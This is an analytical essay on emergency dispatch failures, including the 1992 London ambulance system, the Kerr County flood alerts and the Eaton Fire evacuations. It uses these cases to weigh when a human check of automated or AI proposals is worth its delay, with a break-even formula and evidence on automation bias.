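London's dispatchers originally worked entirely on paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end checked for duplicates and gave the form to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south division. The allocator chose an ambulance using notes kept for each vehicle in an "activation box". A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station, or a radio operator called the crew. The whole process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

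Managers wanted to automate nearly all of this in one step, which no other British emergency service had tried. Equipment in each ambulance would report its position, and the crew would press buttons to show whether they were on their way, with a patient or free. The computer would then propose an ambulance, and if that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could send it without asking an allocator. Formally, the call-taker oversaw the computer by approving its proposals, but a call-taker with no other source of information about the ambulances had little reason to refuse one.

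The software was not ready in January 1992, as planned, so the service introduced it in pieces. By the autumn, staff were using it semi-manually, entering calls on the computer but also printing them. Each division's allocator worked with a radio operator and a dispatcher. If a crew radioed that it was free while the screen showed it as busy, staff could correct the record. They could also choose a different ambulance from the one the computer proposed.

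In trials of the London ambulance dispatch system, an error in a formula made the software fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Radio channels overloaded when crews changed shift, so status reports arrived late. Crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the computer had assigned, and the software sometimes missed the nearest ambulance.

### What changed at 07:00 on 26 October

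That morning, the service switched to the system as its managers had first imagined it.

| | Semi-manual working | From 07:00 on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Computer, paper copies and activation boxes | Computer only |
| Teams | Allocators work with radio operators | Allocators work apart from radio operators and from the staff who correct errors |
| Area | Three divisions | All of London as one pool |
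| Choice of ambulance | Staff can replace the computer's proposal | Staff use only the computer's proposals |
| Who can assign | Allocators | Allocators, and some call-takers if an ambulance is less than 11 minutes away |

Managers also rearranged the control room, so staff sat in unfamiliar places, away from the colleagues they had been solving problems with. The managers told staff to keep radio conversations to a minimum.

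Staff had coped with the software for months before it became unmanageable within a day. According to the inquiry team, nobody had made a relevant change to it in the preceding weeks, and it worked the same way before and during the failure.

The rule about using only the computer's proposals took away the staff's authority to override it, and the other changes left them without the means to know when an override was needed. An allocator who suspected a mistake no longer had a paper record to check, a nearby radio operator who had just spoken to the crew, or a single familiar part of the city to keep in mind.

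### How wrong records multiplied

Few people called early in the morning, and staff could correct wrong ambulance locations and statuses as they appeared. As calls increased, so did these errors, and staff could no longer correct them fast enough.

Suppose a crew drops off a patient at a hospital and presses the button to show it is free, but a radio black spot blocks the signal. The computer still lists the ambulance as busy, so when somebody collapses two streets away, it sends another from several miles away. The next patient in that second ambulance's district then gets one from even farther away. The computer also took longer to calculate journeys for distant ambulances, so it slowed down as the nearby ones ran out.

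Sometimes the computer sent several ambulances to one incident, which left fewer for other incidents. It also put calls that crews had already attended back on the waiting list because the crews' status reports had arrived out of order.

Whenever records were inconsistent, the system produced an "exception message" for a person to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages. The growing queue slowed the computer further, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff could easily forget them. Someone once cleared the whole queue to speed up the system, which probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance on the way.

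Patients' families rang again to ask where the ambulance was. There were too few call-takers, so these repeat calls kept new callers waiting. Crews drove long distances across unfamiliar districts and arrived late to angry crowds. The inquiry team thought the crews' frustration may have made them more likely to press buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which would have created more wrong records.

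The limit on radio conversations freed airtime, so more of the computer's orders reached the crews. But staff had used those conversations to discover when an order was wrong or two ambulances were heading for the same patient. Without them, these mistakes went uncorrected, and the inquiry team concluded that this cancelled out the benefit.

Officials first blamed heavy demand, but the inquiry team found that the service had carried fewer patients than the month's daily average on both 26 and 27 October. Adjusted for the unusual number of repeat calls, call volume was only about 6% above average. The failure itself caused most of the apparent surge. In February 1993, the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, withdrew an earlier statement to Parliament that blamed an excessive number of calls, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates.

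The inquiry found that on those two days "the system did what it had been designed to do". It was designed to find the nearest ambulance that its records showed as available, and it mostly did so. The inquiry team believed that wrong records, rather than errors in the software's choices, caused most of the bad assignments. The system failed because its design needed nearly perfect information at all times.

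The finding slightly understates the software's faults. Of the 1,513 problems formally reported during the project, 81 were still open that morning. Two of these were severe on the service's own scale, and one of the two made the system misread status messages from ambulances, so the software itself caused some of the imperfect information.

On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to semi-manual working, which went reasonably well for the next week. They contacted the station nearest each incident to find a suitable ambulance, and stations could again decide which crew to send. This recovery strengthens the case against the new arrangements, although the service also put more call-takers on each shift, which would have helped under any arrangement.

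### The crash of 4 November

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer slowed down and then froze. This was a separate technical failure. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used a little of the server's memory every time the system sent an ambulance and never released it, so the server eventually ran out of memory.

A second server should have taken over. The supplier had set up that changeover for the paperless system, but nobody had tested it with the printers the service had added as a stopgap. Staff replayed recordings of recent calls to make sure none had been lost, then continued with paper, telephones and radio. London was quiet at that hour, so there was little disruption.

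The two days when the computer kept running and showing plausible assignments did much more harm than the crash, which everyone in the room could see. Even so, people often describe the whole episode as a computer crash.

### The claim that twenty people died

Newspapers and a trade union linked the October failure to as many as 20 deaths, and the claim has lasted. HMP Global Learning Network's *Computer Crashes Send London Rescuers Back to Pen and Paper* states as fact that the crash led to up to 20 deaths, and a Middlesex University catalogue of software failures lists its effect as "Loss of life".

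The inquiry team reported that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. The team asked news organisations that had run stories blaming the service for deaths to make this clear.

This does not prove that the delays killed nobody. The inquiry team left the question to coroners, who often cannot tell whether a patient would have survived if help had come sooner. In the parliamentary debate, the Conservative MP Richard Ottaway named three constituents who had died after long waits, but he did not say whether they had called on those two days. The wife of one had waited eight minutes for an answer. The number of deaths the failure caused is unknown and may be zero.

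Coroners sometimes fault dispatch systems. Patient Safety Learning's *Systemic failings with 999 call handling service criticised* describes the case of Daisy Filby, who died in 2017, aged 90, after waiting almost two hours for an ambulance from a different service, in south-east England. The coroner found that neglect had contributed to her death and criticised the computerised call-handling system. The coroner thought a human would have "realised what was going on" and ranked the calls differently.

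### Software, training, labour conflict or central control

Plenty of evidence indicates that the service rushed the software. Consultants had advised managers to allow 19 months for an off-the-shelf system and much longer for a new one. Managers ordered a new one, gave suppliers less than a year and told them the deadline was not negotiable. They accepted a bid about £700,000 below the next cheapest. The small company that led the project had never built a dispatch system, and the inquiry team doubted that any software company could have succeeded in the time allowed.

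Training was also poor. Many people had learned to use the system so long before it went live that they had forgotten much of what they learned, and the software had kept changing in the meantime. Control room staff and ambulance crews trained separately, so neither group understood how much the other depended on it.

The role of labour conflict is more contentious. Relations between managers and staff had been bitter since a national pay dispute in 1989–90, and managers repeatedly accused crews of deliberately misusing the equipment. Opposition MPs complained that a junior minister had called the problems "behavioural rather than technical" only days before the failure. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse. It judged that some crews had probably misreported their status on purpose, but that this was probably no bigger a problem than failed radio transmissions.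 *Disaster in London* (Dalcher, 1999) gives more weight to the organisation's culture and the financial climate.

The labour conflict and the central design were closely connected. Crews and stations were used to deciding among themselves who would answer a call, and managers expected the computer to end this. But crews could still send a colleague or take another vehicle, and these informal swaps became more harmful because each one now left a wrong record in a system that covered all of London. The inquiry team said that many staff found the system an operational "strait jacket". Bottomley admitted to Parliament that it "requires perfect use throughout", which would have been hard to achieve even without a labour conflict.

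Rushed software, weak training and bad relations explain why so many records were wrong, but all three problems had existed for months while staff kept the service going. The changes made at 07:00 on 26 October explain much better why the service failed when it did. The service made them all at once, so the evidence can't show which loss mattered most: the paper, the divisions, the nearby radio operators or the power to replace the software's proposals.

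### What the failure means for the three premises

The London failure is good evidence for premise 3, that the links to the centre fail. Messages disappeared in black spots, waited on crowded channels or arrived with the wrong content, all on ordinary working days with the network intact.

The failure gives some support to premise 2, that people on the spot have knowledge the centre lacks. Stations knew which crews were actually available, and radio operators learned from conversation what the computer had missed. But much of this was simple information about who was where, which a better system could have recorded.

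The failure barely tests premise 1, that disasters create needs nobody planned for, because the patients needed what London's patients always needed. The system also struggled even with swapping one crew for another, which is ordinary flexibility.

The London failure is weaker evidence than it may appear that teams do better by adjusting to one another. In the arrangement that worked better, allocators still made central decisions, but for three smaller areas, and stations had more say. The failure is evidence for dividing a large area and letting people correct the computer, but it does not show how crews would have managed without an allocator.

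The inquiry team reported that everyone it consulted supported using technology. It found "very little wrong with the overall concepts" of the system and recommended that the service continue to plan for computer-aided dispatch. But it had doubts about running London as a single pool, because nobody had fully proved the benefits and human operators would probably be unable to control more than one division.

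Its plan, which by its own estimate could take up to four years, left automatic assignment until last. At first, the computer would only take calls and print them. Next, it would show allocators where ambulances were, and later suggest which to send. Call-takers would send ambulances themselves only after everyone had complete confidence in the suggestions. In the early stages, staff would give orders on an open radio channel, in case a nearer crew was about to become free. This would have kept the decision at the centre while giving crews an easy way to correct it.

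### Paper was dangerous too

At first, the service had trouble even with paper. McGrath recounts in *The Golden Circle* that it had removed the conveyor belts to make way for the computer system, so it had to employ people to run across the control room with handwritten slips. In June 1994, 11-year-old Nasima Begum died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second public inquiry criticised the service's management, the way it distributed its staff, and "virtually a complete lack of modern technology".

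The ambulance service began using a new call-taking system in early 1996. The share of emergencies that ambulances reached within eight minutes rose from an average of 16% in 1995 to 36% in the last quarter of 1996. The service had also received extra money and an official recommendation to change its rosters, so the new system may not account for all of the improvement. The developers had deliberately left out automatic assignment, and at the end of 2001 staff were still choosing ambulances largely by hand.

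By 2017, software again sent ambulances automatically to most calls, according to London Ambulance Service's *Emergency Operations Centre (EOC) Management of Complex Incidents Procedure* (2017). Dispatchers could ask for suggestions and send a vehicle themselves at any time. If a call changed category and the software sent too many vehicles, it warned the dispatcher to cancel the extra ones. NHS England's *Call Triage and Dispatch* (2024), a specification for ambulance software, states that a system should automatically send the nearest available ambulance to calls in the two most urgent categories.

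Automatic assignment was an extraordinary risk in 1992 and is now a standard requirement, which is a strong reason not to treat the London failure as proof that it can't work. The requirement is weaker evidence that automatic assignment would work in a disaster, because the specification describes what software should do and gives no results from a day when the records were bad.

### The outage of 1 January 2017

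London's dispatch system failed again at half past midnight on New Year's Day 2017. According to London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), an upgrade 18 months earlier had prevented the database from properly emptying its "Recycle Bin". On the busiest night of the year, managing the bin used up all the computing resources, and the system became too slow to use.

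This time, staff had a practised fallback of paper forms and a card index containing the same questions for ranking patients, and extra clinicians monitored those who were waiting. But the paper system could not keep up with New Year's Day, when the service gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. instead of the usual 700 to 800. Neighbouring ambulance services were also busy and could offer only limited help, so the telephone system automatically redirected some calls, and other agencies answered 494 of them.

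The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but it had no record of what staff had done on paper in the meantime. They needed another four hours to enter the paper records and return to normal, so they worked on paper for about six hours.

*Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve* (Cooper, 2017) reports on the inquest into the death of Victor Bede, who had collapsed in the street. Somebody called 999 at 2:18 a.m. and gave up after nine minutes without getting through. An operator called back, and an ambulance arrived shortly after 3 a.m. A witness from the ambulance service called the wait "unacceptable" and said that the computer failure, which also made ambulances harder to locate, had contributed to it. The coroner found that Bede had died of methamphetamine poisoning. She or he had heard no evidence that an earlier arrival would have saved him.

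The same fallback to paper worked well a few months later. During planned maintenance on 26 April 2017, an upgrade failed and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m., with no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. Managers had chosen a quiet night to begin, and everyone knew in advance that the computer would be off. An agency whose only practice with paper comes in such conditions could easily overestimate how well it would cope in a disaster, when the computer failure and the extra calls would come without warning.

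### What a modern AI system would change

Several of the 1992 faults would be much less serious today. Satellite positioning and modern data networks give more accurate locations, and current computers could calculate routes for London's few hundred emergency ambulances almost instantly. A language model could detect when three callers are describing the same accident. It could also answer calls from relatives asking how far away the ambulance is, leaving call-takers free for new emergencies.

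An AI system could also detect errors in its own records. If an ambulance is recorded as treating a patient but has been driving towards its station for ten minutes, it is probably free. The 1992 system did not make such inferences and depended on the crew pressing the right buttons in the right order.

Other faults would remain. An AI system's servers can still fill up, as London's did in 1992 and 2017, and its backup may still be untested under realistic conditions. Crews will still make sensible arrangements among themselves without reporting them, and in a disaster many of these people will be volunteers with no terminal in their vehicle.

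Better guesses could make some errors harder to notice. The exception messages of 1992 overwhelmed the staff, but each was a sign that something in the records did not fit. An AI system that filled every gap with the most likely answer would produce far fewer messages. For example, it might mark an ambulance driving towards its station as free when the crew has picked up a patient they found at the roadside. The dispatcher would see no warning and have no reason to call the crew.

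## Time pressure and the cost of a human check

The dispatcher could catch a mistake like that by calling every crew before trusting the screen. But each call would take about a minute, and patients would have to wait. The time available for a check ends when further delay would do more harm than the check prevents. That can be a day for some decisions and no time at all for others.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

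| Time available | Typical decisions | Harm from delay | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Earthquake alerts | The shaking arrives before the alert | Thresholds set beforehand, review afterwards |
| Minutes | Evacuation orders, dispatch | Fire or water cuts off the way out, patients get worse | A short approval or veto, for some decisions only |
| Hours | Moving supplies and crews | Help starts later than it could have | Approval by someone with time to ask questions |

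Before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, the county fire department had days to move its crews. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) describes the preparations. The National Weather Service first warned of severe winds on December 31, a week ahead. On the morning of January 7, the department kept the outgoing shift at work, roughly doubling the number of people available, and stationed extra engines in advance. Taking an hour to question either decision would have done very little harm, but that night the department had minutes to decide which neighbourhoods to evacuate.

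The time available can also shrink without warning. According to Los Angeles County's summary of the Eaton Fire, which burned Altadena, the sheriff's department had already sent staff and patrol cars to a fire in Pacific Palisades and had to bring them back to help evacuate Altadena. Before the Eaton Fire began, sending them would have looked like a decision with hours to spare.

Sometimes a very long check does almost no harm. During floods in Kerr County, Texas, in July 2026, the sheriff received a report of two bodies and spent hours trying to confirm it before giving the public any numbers, according to KPRC's *‘We were ready to go’* (2026). The report turned out to be unconfirmed, and the delay in announcing a death toll put nobody in more danger.

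### The break-even rule

The middle row of the table is the hardest, because a check of a few minutes may either save lives or cost them. A simple rule compares the two harms. A check pays when:

e·d·L > c·t + (1 − e)·f·M

- e is the chance that the proposal is wrong.
- d is the share of wrong proposals that the person catches.
- L is the loss from a wrong proposal that nobody catches.
- c is the harm that each minute of delay does.
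- t is the number of minutes the check adds.
- f is the share of good proposals that the person wrongly blocks.
- M is the loss from each good proposal blocked.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the harm from waiting plus the harm from blocking good proposals.

Suppose a program proposes where to send a rescue boat and a coordinator checks each proposal. The numbers here are invented, and one unit of harm is the harm caused by a minute's delay, so c = 1. The program is wrong 5% of the time, the coordinator catches 60% of its errors, and each uncaught error causes 100 units of harm. The coordinator also blocks 2% of good proposals, which causes 40 units each time. On average, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.60 × 100 = 3.00 units of harm. It causes 0.95 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.76 units by blocking good proposals, plus one unit for each minute it takes. A two-minute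 check therefore causes 2.76 units, slightly less than it prevents, while a three-minute check causes 3.76 units, which is more than it prevents. The check reduces harm overall only if it takes less than 2.24 minutes, or about 2 minutes 14 seconds.

That limit moves a great deal when one of the numbers changes:

| What changes | Time available |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 min 14 s |
| The coordinator catches 30% of errors | 44 s |
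| Each minute of delay does ten times the harm | 13 s |
| Each minute of delay does a tenth of the harm | 22 min |
| An uncaught error does ten times the harm | 29 min |
| The program is wrong 2% of the time | 25 s |
| The program is wrong 1% of the time | None |

The last two rows weaken the case for having a person approve everything. As the software improves, it makes fewer errors for the coordinator to catch, but the coordinator still blocks good proposals at the same rate. With these numbers, even an instant check does more harm than good once the program is wrong less than about 1.3% of the time. This doesn't hold for the most serious decisions. If an uncaught error did 1,000 units of harm, a program that was wrong only 1% of the time would still justify a check of about five minutes.

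The rule counts delay as harmful even when the proposal was wrong, which slightly overstates the harm from checking when errors are rare. It treats every minute of delay as equally harmful, which is false if the only road floods at a particular moment. It also treats d as fixed, although people usually catch more errors when they look for longer. With the original numbers, each extra minute of checking is worthwhile only if it raises the share of errors caught by at least 20 percentage points.

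Most importantly, t includes the time a proposal waits for the person. Between about 1 and 2 a.m. on the night of the Eaton Fire, crews were dealing with some 30 separate building fires, according to Citygate Associates. The officer in charge of operations received a new request every two minutes on average. Checking each one for two minutes would have taken all of the officer's time.

Queues form well before that point. If proposals arrive at random, one every two and a half minutes on average, and each check takes exactly two minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of four minutes before a check starts, for an average total delay of six minutes. To keep the average delay within 2 minutes 14 seconds, proposals could arrive no more often than about once every ten minutes. An approval step can therefore be useful on a quiet night but harmful on a busy one, even with the same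 coordinator and software.

### A request for an alert in Kerr County

Waiting for a human to approve an alert may have led to deaths in Kerr County's flood of July 2025. The Guadalupe River rose from about 2 feet at 3:45 a.m. on July 4 to about 24 feet an hour later, according to KSAT (2025). At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter in the riverside community of Hunt asked a dispatcher to send residents a CodeRED, the county's mass alert by phone and text. The dispatcher said a supervisor would have to approve it. The alert went out at 5:01 at the earliest, and at least 108 people died in the county. Satija and Grunau (2026), in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*, repeat the common explanation that dispatchers were waiting for approval.

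Sheriff Larry Leitha gave state legislators a different account. He testified that the supervisor approved the alert one minute after the request, according to KSAT's *One month after Hill Country flooding* (2025). If so, approval took one of the 39 minutes. Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025) reports that Leitha attributed the rest to overwhelmed dispatchers, who were trying to write the alert while handling phone calls and radio traffic. Only two county dispatchers were on duty, and more than 400 calls for help came from across the county, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

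Leitha was defending his own office, and KSAT found no record of any alert before 5:34. A former county IT director told the station that a supervisor's approval was standard practice but such a long delay was not. The cause of the delay is unsettled. But if Leitha's account is right, removing the approval step would have saved a minute, while software that sent the message as soon as the supervisor agreed could have saved up to 38.

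Nobody knows how many lives an earlier alert would have saved. The National Weather Service had already sent phone alerts at 1:14, 3:35 and 4:03 a.m., some with instructions to move to higher ground immediately, according to The Texas Tribune's *Can sirens help save lives in the next flood?* (2025). Mobile service was poor near the river's headwaters, where many of the victims were staying.

### Late orders in west Altadena

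The alerts for west Altadena were late mainly because commanders did not know where the fire was. The Eaton Fire started in the mountains above the town at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7, 2025, and half an hour later the wind grounded every aircraft. Residents west of Lake Avenue received no evacuation order until 3:25 a.m. LAist reported that all but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred there.

According to Citygate Associates, commanders heard on the radio at 2:18 a.m. that the fire was moving west, and they began choosing zones to evacuate. At about 3:00, a county representative at the command post relayed the list to the emergency operations centre, where staff prepared the messages and sent them at about 3:25. The main front crossed Lake Avenue almost two hours later, at around 5:13, but embers start fires far ahead of a front. The first confirmed building fire west of the avenue was at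 12:55 a.m., two and a half hours before the order.

McChrystal Group, investigating at the county fire department's request, found "no failure" by the commanders to request evacuation sooner. The state attorney general has opened another investigation. McChrystal Group's finding is persuasive about what the commanders could have known. In an earlier review, a firefighter recalled proposing, before midnight, to evacuate the foothills all the way west. But *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), McChrystal Group's amendment to that review, reports that text messages from the time named only two zones, both in Sierra Madre, at the fire's eastern end.

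Better software could have shortened the 25 minutes, and perhaps some of the 42 minutes before them. It would have helped much less before 2:18, because fire-spread models need regular observations to correct them and no aircraft could supply any. The models that Citygate Associates describe also work only for vegetation, so they could not have predicted the fire's spread through the streets. Any evacuation zones a program proposed that night would have been guesses (a high e in the rule), and the commanders had no better information to check them against (a low d).

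Unclear authority can also slow a check. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found that Los Angeles County's policies contradicted one another about who could decide on evacuation warnings and orders. The county issued 158 such warnings and orders for the Eaton Fire alone.

### False alerts in Hawaii and Los Angeles

False alerts are a reason to check a warning before sending it. On the morning of January 13, 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency misunderstood a drill and alerted the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency did not then require a second officer to confirm such an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A colleague who knew about the drill could have stopped the alert in seconds.

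Having a second officer check the Hawaii alert would have been worth the delay, even though a real missile would leave people only minutes to take shelter. In the rule, e is the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be high even when staff seldom make mistakes. Missile attacks on Hawaii are so rare that any missile alert is more likely to come from an error than from an attack. Floods on the Guadalupe are common, so there is much less reason to doubt a request for a flood alert.

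Much of the harm in Hawaii came after the agency had recognised its mistake. MPR News (2018) gives the times. The agency told the governor at 8:09 a.m., two minutes after the alert, that it was false. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but the governor had forgotten a Twitter password and did not share the correction until 8:24. The agency sent no correction through the alert system itself until 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alarm. Many calls to 911 failed to connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*, so people with unrelated emergencies may have suffered too. A ready-made correction would have reduced L without delaying a real warning.

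At 3:56 p.m. on January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County staff issued an evacuation warning for the area near the Kenneth Fire, and it went to nearly ten million people. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Rep. Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the error to a software failure in which the map of the area never reached the federal alert channel and the software did not flag that it was missing. Los Angeles County (2025) told members of Congress that staff had targeted the message correctly and that it knew of nothing on their screens that would have revealed the problem. A second person checking the screen would therefore probably have approved the warning too. For an error like this one, a check is not worth any time because d is zero.

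The software company, Genasys, added an automatic warning that appears when a message is about to go to the whole county. This is also a good pattern for AI coordination, because the software checks each action against a simple limit and a person has to stop and look only when the action exceeds it, so ordinary alerts aren't delayed.

### Earthquake alerts

An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves and slower, stronger ones. Seismometers near the source detect the fast waves, and software estimates the earthquake's size and location and sends an alert to phones before the strong waves arrive. The strong waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach someone 70 kilometres away after about 20 seconds, and detecting the earthquake uses up part of that time. If a person took ten seconds to approve the alert, the strong waves would travel another 35 kilometres before it went out.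 People closer to the source, who usually face the worst shaking, would lose their warning.

Nobody can usefully review and approve an earthquake alert in ten seconds. People can still oversee the system by setting thresholds beforehand for how strong the evidence must be and how much shaking justifies an alert, then reviewing what happened. Stricter thresholds prevent more false alerts, but they also delay or suppress some true ones because more instruments have to record the earthquake first. Setting them therefore requires deciding whether false alerts are worse than late or missed ones.

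ShakeAlert, the warning system that the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, issued a false alert on December 4, 2025, for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The alert reached phones in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that the system had sometimes overestimated earthquakes but had never before, as far as the geophysicist knew, issued an alert for one that didn't happen.

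*New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (USGS, 2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, the fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up city noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not enough.

Requiring several stations to agree is a sensible threshold if the stations fail independently. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at a given moment, the chance of three all being wrong at that moment would be one in a billion. When all three depend on the same faulty link, they can all be wrong as often as that link fails. A duty officer with a few seconds could not notice the shared link that an engineer could find in an afternoon, so human judgement is most useful in the review afterwards.

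The agency published preliminary findings from that review after 40 days and said any fix would have to keep the alerts extremely fast. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), lawmakers had also asked about the criteria for sending alerts.

A false earthquake alert does some harm, but much less than a missed one, since most people who took cover can just get up again. After the 2025 Texas floods, the researcher Avantika Gori told News From The States that people often receive flood watches that aren't followed by a flood, and the outlet suggested that "alert fatigue" might have been part of the problem. If each false alert makes people slower to respond to the next true one, that harm belongs in L too, although it is very hard to measure.

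### When nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that a coordinator in the middle of a flood doesn't know e, L or c. Experiments can give rough values for d and f, but a program's error rate on ordinary days is a poor predictor of its error rate when half the sensors are under water. The harm from a minute's delay depends on people nobody has found yet. A rule that needs seven numbers could make a guess look more precise than it is.

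The objection holds for using the rule during the event, but it is weaker for using the rule beforehand, because planners can often decide with only a wide range of values for c. In the boat example, if each minute of delay does between half a unit and five units of harm, the time available is between about four and a half minutes and 27 seconds. Across that whole range, a ten-minute approval fails the rule and a 20-second look at the map passes, provided the look still catches 60% of errors. Planners need a more exact value of c only for checks of a length in between.

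Planners can use such results to agree on limits in advance. Los Angeles County had already done this for its maps. Staff once drew each alert area by hand, which the county calls slow and error-prone. Ready-made evacuation zones save time and prevent some mistakes.

Another rule, to warn every zone next to one under an evacuation order, might have alerted some residents of west Altadena much sooner. In January 2025, the county had no such policy, although commanders sometimes issued these warnings. At 9:00 p.m. they ordered people out of two zones immediately east of Lake Avenue. Under the rule, the zones just across the avenue would have received a warning at about the same time, more than six hours before the order at 3:25 a.m., and nobody would have needed to know where the fire was heading. The rule would also send many more warnings to people whom the fire never reaches, put more traffic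 on the roads and perhaps make people less attentive to the next alert. Commanders and some nearby cities had already debated that evening how many people to displace.

After its 2025 disaster, Kerr County also committed to setting written limits on who may trigger a siren and under what conditions. The Texas Tribune reported that an early plan would have triggered sirens when the river reached a certain level. In the system that followed, the gauges supply data automatically but authorised managers control the sirens, according to *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions* from UGRA, the local river authority. Stuart Gross, a code enforcement officer in the nearby city of Ingram, told Satija and Grunau that a system was no good if it needed "somebody who actually has to push the button".

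The river flooded again on July 16, 2026. Officials sent the first alert at 1:36 a.m., issued 59 notices in all, and sounded three sirens under the county's protocols, according to KPRC. They had confirmed one death by the next day. The comparison with 2025 is encouraging, but it is unclear how much the new rules contributed, because nearby communities had been flooding for about two days and crews were already in place. A state representative quoted by The Kerr County Lead's *Officials* (2026) said, "We had heads up this time."

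Limits fail when the next disaster differs from the one people planned for. On the first evening of the Eaton Fire, commanders treated Lake Avenue as a western boundary partly because a fire in 1993 had moved east. The boundary worked for hours, until the fire turned west. Kerr County clustered its first sirens near the youth camps that flooded in 2025, but in 2026 the worst damage was farther downstream. Limits also depend on good measurements. A rule based on river level can't respond to a rise that no gauge records, and shortly before the 2026 flood, the county had nine gauges on the Guadalupe, with just one on each of its two upper forks.

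Someone therefore has to keep checking whether the limits still make sense. Citygate Associates recommend that commanders of very dangerous fires immediately appoint a specialist whose only job is to judge whether the strategy is working. This specialist could oversee an AI system without approving each order, and would have perhaps half an hour to notice that the fire had changed direction, while someone approving a single order might have two minutes.

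### Actions that can be undone

The other reply to the objection is that people can correct many actions already under way. A coordinator can send Boat 4 at once, check the order while the boat is moving, and turn it around if the order was wrong. The appeal is clear even if c is unknown, because the check no longer delays the boat.

The rule can take account of this. Let r be the share of the loss from a wrong action that a later correction can still prevent, and assume that the coordinator catches the same errors, and wrongly reverses the same good orders at the same cost, whether the check comes before or after. Checking first is then better than checking afterwards only when:

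e·d·(1 − r)·L > c·t

In the boat example, if turning the boat around prevents half the loss, the left side is 1.50. The two-minute check, which narrowly beat having no check, is then worse than sending the boat and checking on the way. If the mistake can't be repaired, as when a crew opens a floodgate to save one district and floods another, r is zero and the case for requiring approval first is much stronger.

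An agency that gives a program different authority for different actions can use r to decide which actions need human approval. A program might send a boat towards a flooded district without approval but need a person's agreement to pull a crew off a rescue it has begun. It might warn a neighbourhood by itself but leave mandatory evacuation to a commander. The harm from the second action in each pair is harder to reverse, so a minute of thought is worth more.

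An order may be hard to undo even when it is easy to cancel on a screen. A boat that has travelled the wrong way for ten minutes needs ten minutes to come back. Los Angeles County cancelled its mistaken alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds but did not issue a corrected message until 20 minutes later, and some phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active in the following days. Corrections also need a working communications link, which many people on Japan's coast lacked after the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake.

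Repeatedly reversing orders does more harm than testing each order separately would show, because a crew that receives six changes in an hour may stop obeying any of them.

Holding an order back can be irreversible even if the coordinator sends it later, because people may no longer be able to act on it. During the 2025 Guadalupe River flood, someone who could have walked to higher ground at 4:22 a.m. may have had no way out by 5:01.

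## Whether supervisors catch the system's mistakes

Waiting for a human check makes sense only if the person doing it notices mistakes. The coordinator in the boat example caught 60% of the program's errors, but that figure was made up for illustration. Trials in call centres suggest that staff sometimes ignore good advice, and that their corrections can make a program's choices worse.

### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

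Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking. For example, a coordinator might approve the software's plan to send Boat 4 down Mill Street without looking at the flood gauge, or assume the street is safe because the software gave no warning. The lack of a warning is harder to question than advice because nothing appears on the screen.

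Supervisors can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. A coordinator who has dismissed five false warnings about Mill Street may also dismiss a sixth that is true.

Time pressure, workload and loss of practice can each lead to either mistake. A coordinator with ten seconds to decide may approve a bad order without time to check it, or may leave a good warning unread. A coordinator with forty calls waiting can clear the screen fastest by approving every order and closing every warning. Someone who no longer assigns boats by hand may not notice that a route is dangerous, or may reject an unusual but correct route because they have forgotten the streets that make it work.

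People also agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this anchoring bias. Having more time weakens the effect. In experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, described in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), people disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to consider them and 67% of the time when they had 25.

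With an extra 15 seconds, participants therefore caught about one more in every five wrong predictions. That gain per second is much larger than the one needed to make a longer check worthwhile in the boat example. But participants still missed a third of the wrong predictions. They could also spend all 25 seconds on one decision, while a coordinator in a flood may have to answer the phone during that time.

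### Trials in emergency call centres

Dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest from what the caller says, because the caller needs to begin chest compressions at once. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and updated its estimate of the chance of one every second. For 16 months, whenever the program detected a possible cardiac arrest, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it.

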